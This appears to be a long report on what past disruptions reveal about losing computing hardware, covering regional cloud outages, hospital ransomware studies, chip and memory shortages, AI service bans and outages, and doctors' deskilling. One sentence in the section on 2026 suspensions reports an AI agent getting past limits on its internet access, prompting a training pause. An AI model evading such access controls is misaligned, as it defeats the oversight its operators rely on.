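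Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said regional computer problems were disrupting its mobile banking and contact centre. Kahn reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Neither he nor EnterpriseAM gives the number of failed payments, so the financial harm is hard to judge. EnterpriseAM's own website was down for more than a day until the company moved it to a backup in another country.

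Companies and government bodies that already had backups in several AWS regions were unaffected. Amazon advised everyone else to restore their services elsewhere, ideally in Europe. Moving abroad was harder for some customers because Gulf governments want their residents' data kept in the country. A bank that kept everything in the UAE to satisfy its regulator could lose both of its backups if it had two there.

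People could have foreseen that one war might damage two zones. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, had recently co-written a study of infrastructure that much of the world depends on, including data centres. He told Kahn that he had spoken to many senior officials and found that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way". It would have been harder to foresee which companies had paid for a backup abroad, because AWS and its customers say little about such arrangements for security reasons.

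### Patients in hospitals under attack

Ransomware attacks provide the best evidence about deaths, because criminals have attacked enough hospitals for researchers to compare them. An early version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, called the expected effect on health ambiguous. News reports described cancelled operations and diverted ambulances, but many studies had found that American hospitals give patients more treatment than does them any good, so the attacks might not harm patients at all.

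The economists Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay identified 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), the published version of their study, compares patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home or died in the five weeks before it. Patients with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and are usually sicker, so the two groups would tend to differ even without an attack. To account for this, the economists made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked.

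At those other hospitals, patients who were there on the day of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than the earlier patients. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 1.18 points wider. After adjusting for age, illness and treatment, Neprash and colleagues put the extra risk at 1.27 points, a 34 per cent increase over the average death rate of 3.74 per cent. The increase was 38 per cent when they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison.

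These estimates are uncertain. The standard error on the 1.27 points implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or a relative increase of 11 to 57 per cent. The early version also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of those who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway. The total number of deaths was small, partly because attacks were rare. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the published study of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the whole period, or about one a month.

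Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The commentary *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* says that attacked hospitals have to use emergency procedures for more than 24 days on average. If both figures are right, many hospitals were treating their usual number of patients before they had all their computers back.

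Nearby hospitals also helped by taking in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, according to McGlave and colleagues. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in those hospitals.

Some smaller studies are less reassuring about neighbouring hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near an organisation that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More ambulances arrived, people waited longer, and more left without seeing a doctor. Straw and colleagues cite another study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of people with a cardiac arrest outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent. A local study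 of cardiac arrests can include only a few patients, so the exact size of that fall is unreliable. Both results are still compatible with the finding of Neprash and colleagues, because a crowded emergency department may be deadly for someone who needs help within minutes and make no difference to a patient already admitted.

The WannaCry ransomware spread through Britain's National Health Service in May 2017. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found no significant change in total hospital activity that week, though infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had higher death rates that year than their patients' conditions would predict. This is weak evidence that the attack killed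 anyone, since hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems too.

### Harms that nobody had listed

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and also searched posts by patients and staff on the website Reddit. They collected 316 kinds of harm, 132 from the studies and 184 from the posts. Many were easy to foresee, such as delayed scans and blood tests. Others depended on a detail of how one hospital worked:

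- At a hospital in Dax, France, staff could no longer check the digital record showing which surgical instruments were sterile, so surgeons cancelled operations.
- Locked doors that opened electronically kept staff from patients who needed urgent treatment.
- Nurses gave patients bells and whistles because the call buttons had stopped working.
- Maternity staff could not register births, and some babies went home without any official record of them.

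The Dax case illustrates a second-order effect. An inventory of surgical equipment would not have included the record system, and an inventory of computers would probably not have shown its connection to the operating theatre. But the staff who sterilised the instruments would have mentioned the system immediately if someone had asked what they needed to release a tray.

Anonymous posts are poor evidence that any particular event happened, and they cannot show how common a harm was, because people with a bad experience are more likely to write one. But official records understate harm, because staff usually report mistakes through the same computers that an attack has disabled. Straw and colleagues also found posts from staff who said their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems. The published count of harms is therefore probably too low, and the undercount is likely to be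 largest where the most systems have failed.

Some effects also take time to appear. At one cancer centre, visits for chemotherapy and similar treatments initially fell by 63 per cent. Such a delay might shorten a patient's life without adding to that month's deaths. One study in the review compared a year with a ransomware attack to years without one and found no difference in deaths or length of stay. The attack may have done little harm, or a yearly average may be too coarse to show it.

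### Help from outside

In every case, people recovered using equipment or staff that the failure had not affected. CrowdStrike's customers still had their computers and only needed to repair the software. The Korean government moved destroyed systems to Daegu and brought in experts from two research institutes. Gulf companies switched to data centres on other continents, and American ambulances drove to the next hospital.

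This makes the results difficult to scale up. If one hospital in a region loses its computers, the extra deaths among its patients might be about 1 per 100 admissions, as Neprash and colleagues estimate, while its neighbours take the emergencies. Multiplying that figure by the number of hospitals in the world would assume that each of them still had neighbours with working computers. Even in present-day attacks, the review by Straw and colleagues found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far from rural hospitals as from urban ones, in both distance and travel time.

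The outages were also too short to show what happens when machines wear out and nobody can replace them. The disease-reporting system was down for 32 days, and no hospital in these studies had to plan for losing its computers permanently. A hospital that expects its records back next week can postpone hip replacements until then, but not indefinitely.

On the other hand, short outages catch people when they are least prepared. Korean health officials had a usable form within a day, and American hospitals were treating their normal numbers of patients within three weeks. Because substitutes improve with time, anyone judging the following month by the first few days of either outage would have overestimated the disruption.

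## What chip shortages revealed about supply chains

Chip shortages last much longer than those computer outages did, and they affect factories in many countries at once. They also show whether companies and governments know which chips they depend on, because a firm that has overlooked one finds out when deliveries stop.

### How carmakers ran out of chips

Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected weak sales and sharply cut their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the spare capacity to electronics companies, whose sales were rising because people were working and studying at home. American car output was back to normal by July 2020, but chipmakers could not quickly switch their factories back, and output began to fall again in November. It did not return to its 2019 level until August 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022).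 A cold spell in Texas and a fire at an important supplier of car chips in Japan made the shortage worse.

Car plants stood idle even though chip output was rising, because demand exceeded supply. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* notes that chip factories ran at over 90 per cent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for plants that need regular maintenance. But demand for the chips that buyers singled out was up to 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019.

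The US Department of Commerce estimated that the shortage took 240 billion dollars off US GDP in 2021. In Financial Advisor's *Biden Aide Says Semiconductor Shortage Cost 1% of U.S. GDP*, the White House economic adviser Brian Deese said the loss was probably a full percentage point of GDP, about the same amount. The Day's *Put in park* (2021), published that May, had already cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that a shortage affecting some 169 US industries could cost up to 1 per cent of GDP. Either Goldman forecast the total well or officials later reused its number.

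The official count of lost cars raises the same doubt. The department said that carmakers built 7.7 million fewer cars in 2021 because of the shortage, but the consulting firm AlixPartners had published that exact number as a forecast before the year ended.

In late January 2021, AlixPartners expected the shortage to cost carmakers 61 billion dollars in revenue that year. By May it expected 110 billion and 3.9 million lost vehicles (Irwin, *Semiconductor Shortage to Cost Automakers $110B in 2021*, 2021). Its later forecast was 210 billion, more than three times the first (Auto Remarketing, *AlixPartners*). Another forecaster, IHS Markit, thought in February that the problem might last until the third quarter (Axios, *"Chip famine" slams the auto industry*, 2021). In that quarter, falling car sales took more than two percentage points off US economic growth (Anchorage Daily News, *Manufacturers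 have less than 5 days supply of some computer chips*, 2022).

These forecasters specialised in the car industry and were predicting a shortage that had already begun. AlixPartners blamed part of its May revision on events that would normally have been minor but that matter far more when nobody has spare chips.

### What the buyers knew

In September 2021, about ten months after American car output began to slip, the US Department of Commerce asked companies to describe their chip supplies. More than 150 companies answered voluntarily, including nearly every major chip producer. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5. An American factory with so little stock would have to stop if an overseas chip plant closed for two or three weeks.

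Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* reports that the figure covers only the 160 components that companies had named as the most difficult to buy. Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* says that it comes from only 25 chip users. Stocks of scarce parts are bound to be low, so the survey doesn't show how long an average factory could have kept running.

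The more worrying finding was that chip buyers "don't always know where the chips they need originate". This is understandable given how many companies can be involved. A carmaker might buy a brake unit from one company, which buys the control board from a second. The second company buys a microcontroller from a third, which has it made at a factory in Taiwan. The carmaker has a contract only with the first company. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, but here each of those people knew about only one part of the supply chain.

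After the 2011 earthquake in Japan cut off its supplies, Toyota built a database called Rescue, which maps its suppliers and their suppliers in turn. The records for a single headlight include even the producers of the lubricants used on its rubber pieces, according to BloombergQuint's *How Toyota's Supply Chain Helped It Weather the Chip Shortage*. Toyota's purchasing chief said that Rescue had cut the time needed to locate a problem from two weeks to 12 hours (Fortune, 2021). Toyota also made suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long new ones took to arrive (Shirouzu, *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*).

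Toyota's efforts helped, though Axios named it among the carmakers cutting output in February 2021. Toyota showed that a determined company can collect much of the information a planner would need. But it had ten years to prepare after learning from a disaster, and its suppliers answered because they wanted its business. A secret group would not have that leverage. Rescue is also a computer system, so if all advanced chips failed, Toyota would lose its supply chain map just when it needed it.

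### Cheap chips that stop expensive products

Most of the scarce chips in 2021 were old and simple. The Commerce Department's list of scarce chips included microcontrollers made with 40 to 250 nm processes, analog chips and parts for sensors. The Chicago Fed cites an estimate that 95 per cent of the more than 1,000 chips in an average petrol or diesel car come from such mature processes. These chips sell for little, so chipmakers have less reason to build factories for them. Analysts put growth in mature capacity at 2 per cent a year, compared with more than 10 per cent for the whole industry.

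The same kind of chip caused trouble again in 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple parts such as transistors in enormous numbers. On 30 September, the Dutch government ordered restrictions on Wingtech's control of Nexperia, and an Amsterdam court also intervened. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026), Nexperia's Dutch side then stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese operations. Nexperia's Chinese arm told Yicai Global that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, China, that assembles and tests finished chips (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

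The standoff over Nexperia threatened car production in Europe and around the world, according to The Business Times' *Europe and China's feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*. The Dutch order concerned control of the company. Its effect on carmakers was second-order and depended on where Nexperia happened to package its chips.

If a 30,000-dollar car needs a ten-cent transistor that the carmaker can't quickly replace, losing the transistor costs the carmaker 30,000 dollars in sales. Yet a planner who ranked chips by price or sophistication would put it near the bottom of the list. The same problem affects the chemicals used to make chips. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and that a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must be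 exceptionally pure.

An event that disabled only advanced chips would leave simple ones working. But a planner still could not assume that losing an inexpensive advanced chip in an obscure machine would be harmless.

### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 AI caused a memory shortage, because accelerators need a great deal of high-bandwidth memory. This consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked to move data faster, and it takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as standard DRAM, according to Mint's *The AI frenzy is creating a big problem for consumer electronics*. Three companies earn more than 90 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue, and all three were moving capacity to high-bandwidth memory because it was more profitable. By January 2026, the price of the kind of DRAM used in most consumer electronics had risen 1,360 per cent since April 2025.

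Products that had nothing to do with AI became dearer or scarcer:

- **Phones:** In February, Wu, Mochizuki and Lee (2026), in *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels deepening supply crunch for chips*, reported that DRAM could soon make up 30 per cent of the cost of a cheap phone's parts, up from 10 per cent a year earlier. By July, higher costs were weakening sales of mass-market phones and computers, and makers of cheaper devices were falling further behind premium brands, according to Li (2026), in *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers*.
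- **Games consoles:** Wu and colleagues also reported that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029.
- **Cars:** Huang (2026), in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*, counted cars with many electronic features among the products hit hardest, especially in China.

Some people had foreseen this kind of trouble. In 2022 the Chicago Fed warned that demand from other industries would continue to affect the price and supply of car chips, but it had in mind makers of products like computers and phones. It is less clear whether anyone predicted the memory shortage itself before prices took off in 2025. Later forecasts kept pushing back the end of the shortage. In February 2026 the head of computer maker Lenovo expected it to last at least through the year. By August, Samsung's finance chief expected it to deepen in 2027 and supplies to stay tight through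 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026).

The shortage also shows that even the direction of a second-order effect can be uncertain. If every accelerator failed and nobody could replace them, memory makers would lose their best customers. They could return to making ordinary DRAM, getting three or four times as much memory from each wafer, so phones and laptops would become cheaper. If owners could replace their accelerators, they would all order new ones at once. The memory shortage would then get much worse, and a phone maker with no involvement in AI might be unable to build phones.

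### Measuring how far a disaster spreads

The 2011 earthquake, which prompted Toyota to map its suppliers, also gave economists a rare chance to measure how a loss spreads from firm to firm. It struck a small part of the Japanese economy very hard, and it did not choose firms for their business connections. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, proceeded as follows:

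1. They took a credit-reporting agency's records of some 750,000 Japanese firms, which list each firm's suppliers and customers.
2. They found 20,861 firms with headquarters in the 41 municipalities that the government had declared severely affected or restricted because of the nuclear accident.
3. They counted how many links separated every other firm from these. A direct customer is one link away, a customer's customer is two, and so on. They counted links to suppliers in the same way.
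4. They compared the sales growth of firms up to four links away with that of firms in the same industry and prefecture that were five or more links away. They left out every firm based in the four worst-hit prefectures, since damaged roads or power lines might have harmed those firms directly.

In the year after the earthquake, the sales of direct customers grew 3.8 percentage points less than those of the comparison firms. The gap was 2.8 points for customers' customers and 2.1 points for customers four links away. Suppliers also suffered, because firms that had stopped producing no longer bought from them. The gap was 3.1 points for direct suppliers and 1.0 point for those four links away.

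Carvalho and colleagues included only firms with sales figures for all three years, so any firm that the tsunami put out of business is missing. Among the firms they included, those inside the disaster area did only 3.3 points worse than those in the rest of Japan, and so appear to have been hit less hard than their customers.

Several checks support the main result. Some customers might have owned a damaged plant, so the economists repeated the comparison with single-plant firms. The gap was smaller, at 2.3 points for both direct customers and direct suppliers. Power cuts can't explain the result, because it also appeared in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency and kept its supply. When the economists replaced the real supply links with random ones, almost all of the effect vanished.

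The four prefectures produce about 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 points. Multiplying the two gives a national loss of only 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues estimate the actual loss at 0.47 points, nearly five times as much. In their model, the loss would have been 0.21 points if no firm inside the disaster area had traded with any firm outside it. More than half of the loss therefore came through supply links.

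The economists also used their model to forecast the effects of an expected earthquake in Japan's Tokai region, a centre of manufacturing. They estimated a more than 50 per cent chance of a loss of 0.48 points within 30 years, and a more than 10 per cent chance that the loss would reach up to 2.17 points. Conditions for prediction are best when economists have a good map of supply links and a past disaster to learn from, because they can then estimate the total damage without knowing which firms will suffer. They would have neither for a worldwide loss of chips. The method also needs firms that the event barely affected, and there might not be any after such a loss.

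### How long substitutes took

People did find ways around all these shortages. In an earlier version of the earthquake study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links. Japan's industrial production was down by 13.4 per cent in April 2011 but had returned to its earlier growth rate within a year of the earthquake. Both halves of Nexperia looked for ways to do without the other. The Chinese half found other sources of wafers, while the Dutch half, according to Wingtech's chairwoman, was investing about 300 million dollars so that 90 per cent of its capacity would be outside China by mid-2026. (Their legal dispute outlasted the rebuilding. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported the latest lawsuit that November.)

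Carmakers began to redesign their products to use fewer kinds of chip, which let them order more of each and gave them more influence with suppliers. They also approved several suppliers for the same part in advance. Approval takes time because a chip that fails in a moving car can kill someone, so the carmaker has to test each type of chip from each factory, even when two factories belong to the same company.

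| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Using up stocks of the scarcest chips, US buyers in 2021 | Less than 5 days |
| Using up the stocks that Toyota required | 2 to 6 months |
| Approving a new supplier | Often months |
| Rebuilding Nexperia's supply chain in China | About a year |
| Returning US car output to its 2019 level | Nearly two years |
| Building a new chip factory | Up to 3 to 5 years |

The gap between the first row and the others explains why factories stopped even though most of them eventually found a solution. The shortage could also delay new chip factories, because in 2022 makers of chip-making equipment were struggling to get enough chips for their machines.

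### New chips and installed chips

A shortage reduces the supply of new chips, but installed chips keep working. In 2021, a family that couldn't buy a new car could keep driving its old one, and the average car on American roads was already more than 12 years old. Carmakers suffered because every car they build needs new chips, while hospitals and banks mostly use the computers they already have.

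If servers last five years, owners replace a fifth of them each year. A shortage that cuts deliveries by 20 per cent for two years then leaves them with 8 per cent fewer servers than they wanted, and they can avoid even that by keeping old machines a little longer. In the earlier worked example, with an elasticity of 0.2, losing 8 per cent of the input lowers output by only 0.1 per cent, whereas losing 90 per cent lowers it by 68 per cent. The shortages are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if installed chips stopped working. They are much better evidence of what would happen if production of new advanced chips ended, although production would then fall to zero, whereas in 2021 it was still growing.

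If installed chips failed, everyone would need replacements at the same time. Even if factories could run as before, they would take five years to replace all the servers in this example. In 2022, a rise in demand of at most 17 per cent from its 2019 level left some chip buyers waiting up to four times as long as before the pandemic. A hospital that needed a server would compete with every other buyer for five years' worth of production.

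## What happened when AI services were withdrawn

If every accelerator failed, most AI services would stop the same day. Some have already been unavailable for hours or weeks because a regulator blocked them or a company's systems failed. The chips survived each time, and users could nearly always switch to another AI service. Even so, these interruptions are the most direct evidence of what people do when they lose AI they are used to. They also help test the assumption that everyone would simply go back to how they worked before.

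### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, about four months after its release. The authority saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the damage within three weeks in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used time-stamped records of every change on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all, by counting how many published a release, a finished version of a program that other people can install.

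On an average day, about 2.4 per cent of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. On the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban, the Italian rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference. Meanwhile, Italians' Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply, and so did their use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost output because they spent time regaining access.

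The evidence for the 50 per cent figure is fairly weak. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 91 per cent. Three broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no significant effect, and programmers who listed no organisation showed none on any measure.

In 2024 the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the first four working days of the ban with the same weekdays a week earlier. This time they found no overall change in output, although Italian programmers closed nearly a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other listed tasks). Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to be active on the first two working days, and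 project owners accepted a larger share of the changes these programmers proposed.

Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because it was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. Models have improved much since then, so beginners who lost access today would be less likely to benefit.

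The same researchers first concluded that the ban halved output and, fourteen months later, that it had no overall effect. Someone forecasting the effect beforehand would have had no data to help them choose between those conclusions.

During the ban, programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant, and rival chatbots such as Claude and Google's Bard. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so the ban was harder to get around at the office than at home. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that financial analysts in Italy did use less AI during the ban, judging by signs of machine-written text in their work. The Italian analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. If accelerators failed everywhere, the rival chatbots would stop working too, and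 a VPN would not restore access.

### Outages as experiments

Outages usually come without warning and end within hours, so economists can use them to test whether people rely on a service. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the drop at about 6 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, which is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to digest the news quickly.

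A few hours of lower trading volume does little harm in itself, because someone who can't get a summary of a company report at eleven can trade at three. Cheng told Lee that the fear that one tool's outage could shut down a market was "unwarranted because competing tools are available". That argument is reasonable if the outage affects only OpenAI.

Other researchers have used outages to study who gains from AI. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors began trading in line with an AI's reading of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped doing so during outages. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 per cent a year more than other hedge funds, after adjustment for risk, and uses outages to support the claim that AI was the cause. Some of that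 gain presumably comes at the expense of the investors they trade with, so society would lose less than the funds would. Losing AI might even reduce risk in the whole market. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, uses 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 and argues that AI adds to this risk by leading small investors to buy and sell the same things at the same time.

Trading volume can't show whether people need AI to run something or only to build it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, found a setting where running and building are separate. Wu compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 technology providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with the records of Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) on which automated programs trade. The ledger shows every trade these programs make and when somebody releases a new one.

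When OpenAI or Anthropic had an eight-hour outage, the number of owners releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level that day. It was 82 per cent the next day, 66 per cent on the third day and 123 per cent on the fourth. Over the four days, about 15 per cent fewer owners than usual released a program. Wu counted owners by blockchain address, and one owner may have several. The rise on the fourth day looks like people catching up, but it may be chance, because its confidence interval runs from 90 to 169 per cent.

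Programs that were already running were barely affected. During outages at any of the AI companies, the most common kind of trade, which exploits price differences between markets, continued at 99 per cent of its normal rate. This makes sense because a program has to decide on a trade within milliseconds and a language model takes several seconds to reply, so nobody would build one into the trading itself. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall during outages, but Wu could not establish why. Unlike a trading program, a helpline on which a model writes each answer would stop answering at once.

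Wu found no clear difference between 2025 and 2026 in how far releases fell, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large change in either direction. A larger fall in 2026 could have suggested that people had come to depend more on AI.

Users have often experienced short outages. Wu counted 709 disruptions at 17 companies that train their own models. Each affected software developers and lasted between one hour and a day. The disruptions averaged less than four hours, but at least one company was having one about a seventh of the time. Wu excluded disruptions longer than a day, so the study can't show what people do when they can't wait for service to return.

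### The suspensions of 2026

A longer interruption came in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone, as Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* explains. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

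Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what customers lost in that time. The loss was probably small, because they had used Fable 5 for only a few days, too little time to reorganise their work around it, and they still had other models.

Fable 5 was also different when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked sensitive requests and sometimes harmless ones, and it limited how much subscribers could use the model for the first days. BridgeMind, a group that tests AI models, reported that the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this. Customers who had adjusted to losing the model may have had to adjust again.

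In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after one of its agents got past limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). There seems to be no published estimate of how the pause affected customers.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

People can go back to an old method only if they can still use it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

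*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before AI software came into routine use and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand examinations.

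If AI caused the fall, these doctors did worse without it than they had before they ever used it. But the study was observational, and the review notes that seasonal variation, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the result. For example, if staff tended to choose AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which only partly addresses this. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone, in a reaction reprinted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

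The Polish doctors also still had the software for their other patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took AI away from thirteen endoscopists in Norway to see what would happen, and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with it, and after losing it. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

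| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, while others had feared a decline. Pedersen's team suggests that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether.

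That is possible, but the trial is too small to settle it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

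Neither study included anyone who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the start. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 examinations beforehand. A doctor who trains with the software has no earlier unaided skill to return to if it is withdrawn.

Losing a tool does not always leave people less skilled. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant failed, the agents kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. People may keep more of the benefit when a tool shows them how to do the work than when it does part of the work for them.

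### Why people can't always go back

A company that cut staff after adopting AI tools doesn't get those workers back when it loses the tools. Experiments that Wu cites found that AI assistants let programmers complete about a quarter more tasks. Suppose two firms each had 100 programmers and completed 1,000 tasks a month. With AI, the first firm kept everyone and completed 1,250 tasks, while the second cut its staff to 80 and still completed 1,000. If the AI disappears, the first firm drops back to 1,000 and the second drops to 800, a fifth below where it started.

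More generally, if a firm has kept a share $s$ of its staff, and each of them now works at a fraction $k$ of their old unaided speed, its output falls to $sk$ of what it was before AI. If the second firm's programmers have also lost a tenth of their speed, its output falls to $0.8\times0.9=0.72$ of the earlier level, or 720 tasks. The firm can try to rehire the 20 people it let go, who took some of its local knowledge with them, but every other firm that made the same cuts would be advertising in the same week.

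The older tools that AI services replaced may also be unavailable. Suppose an electricity company replaced its recorded phone menu with an AI agent and cancelled the menu's licence, and the supplier has since stopped selling the product. If the company lost the agent, it would have neither system, even though the menu ran on an ordinary processor and didn't need an accelerator.

A resource that programmers share has declined in a similar way. Before ChatGPT, a programmer with a problem would often search Stack Overflow, a forum where other programmers answer questions. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research which found that people used the forum less as ChatGPT spread. Its old answers are still useful for old software, but a question about this year's software needs somebody to answer it. It would be easy to leave this fallback out of an inventory because no single firm decided to give it up.

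The claim that people would simply return to their old ways of working holds up best where they adopted AI recently. Nobody in Italy had used ChatGPT six months before the Italian ban, so programmers still had their old habits and the forum when the ban began. The claim also holds where AI was added to work that people never stopped doing, as with the AI-enabled medical devices that only change the order in which a radiologist reads scans.

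Products made with an AI's help can keep working after the AI is withdrawn. Billing software written by an AI, for example, will keep sending bills as long as it runs on an ordinary processor. But a company that uses it will have trouble when a tax rate changes and somebody has to edit code that no one there has ever read.

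## How well experts have forecast large sudden losses

The world has never lost most of its computing hardware, so any estimate of the consequences is a forecast. Experts have made forecasts for two disasters of a similar size that have not happened. One is a conflict that cuts the world off from Taiwan's chip factories. The other is an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Some experts also predicted economic collapse from the Year 2000 computer bug and from the end of Russian gas deliveries to Germany. Both events happened, so those forecasts can be compared with the results.

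### A conflict over Taiwan

Estimates of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan range from about 2 trillion dollars to more than 10 trillion. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the forecasters chose to count.

The lower figure is from Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, which describes work that the American research firm did in 2022. Its analysts supposed that China blockaded Taiwan and stopped all its trade. They then estimated how much yearly business would be at risk on the first day:

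- about $565 billion of trade with Taiwan, leaving out electronics and cars;
- as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies whose products need Taiwanese chips;
- more than $270 billion of trade between China and the rest of the world, because nervous banks would stop financing it.

These add up to about 2.4 trillion dollars. For the largest item, the analysts assumed that an industry getting 70 per cent of its chips from TSMC would lose 70 per cent of its revenue.

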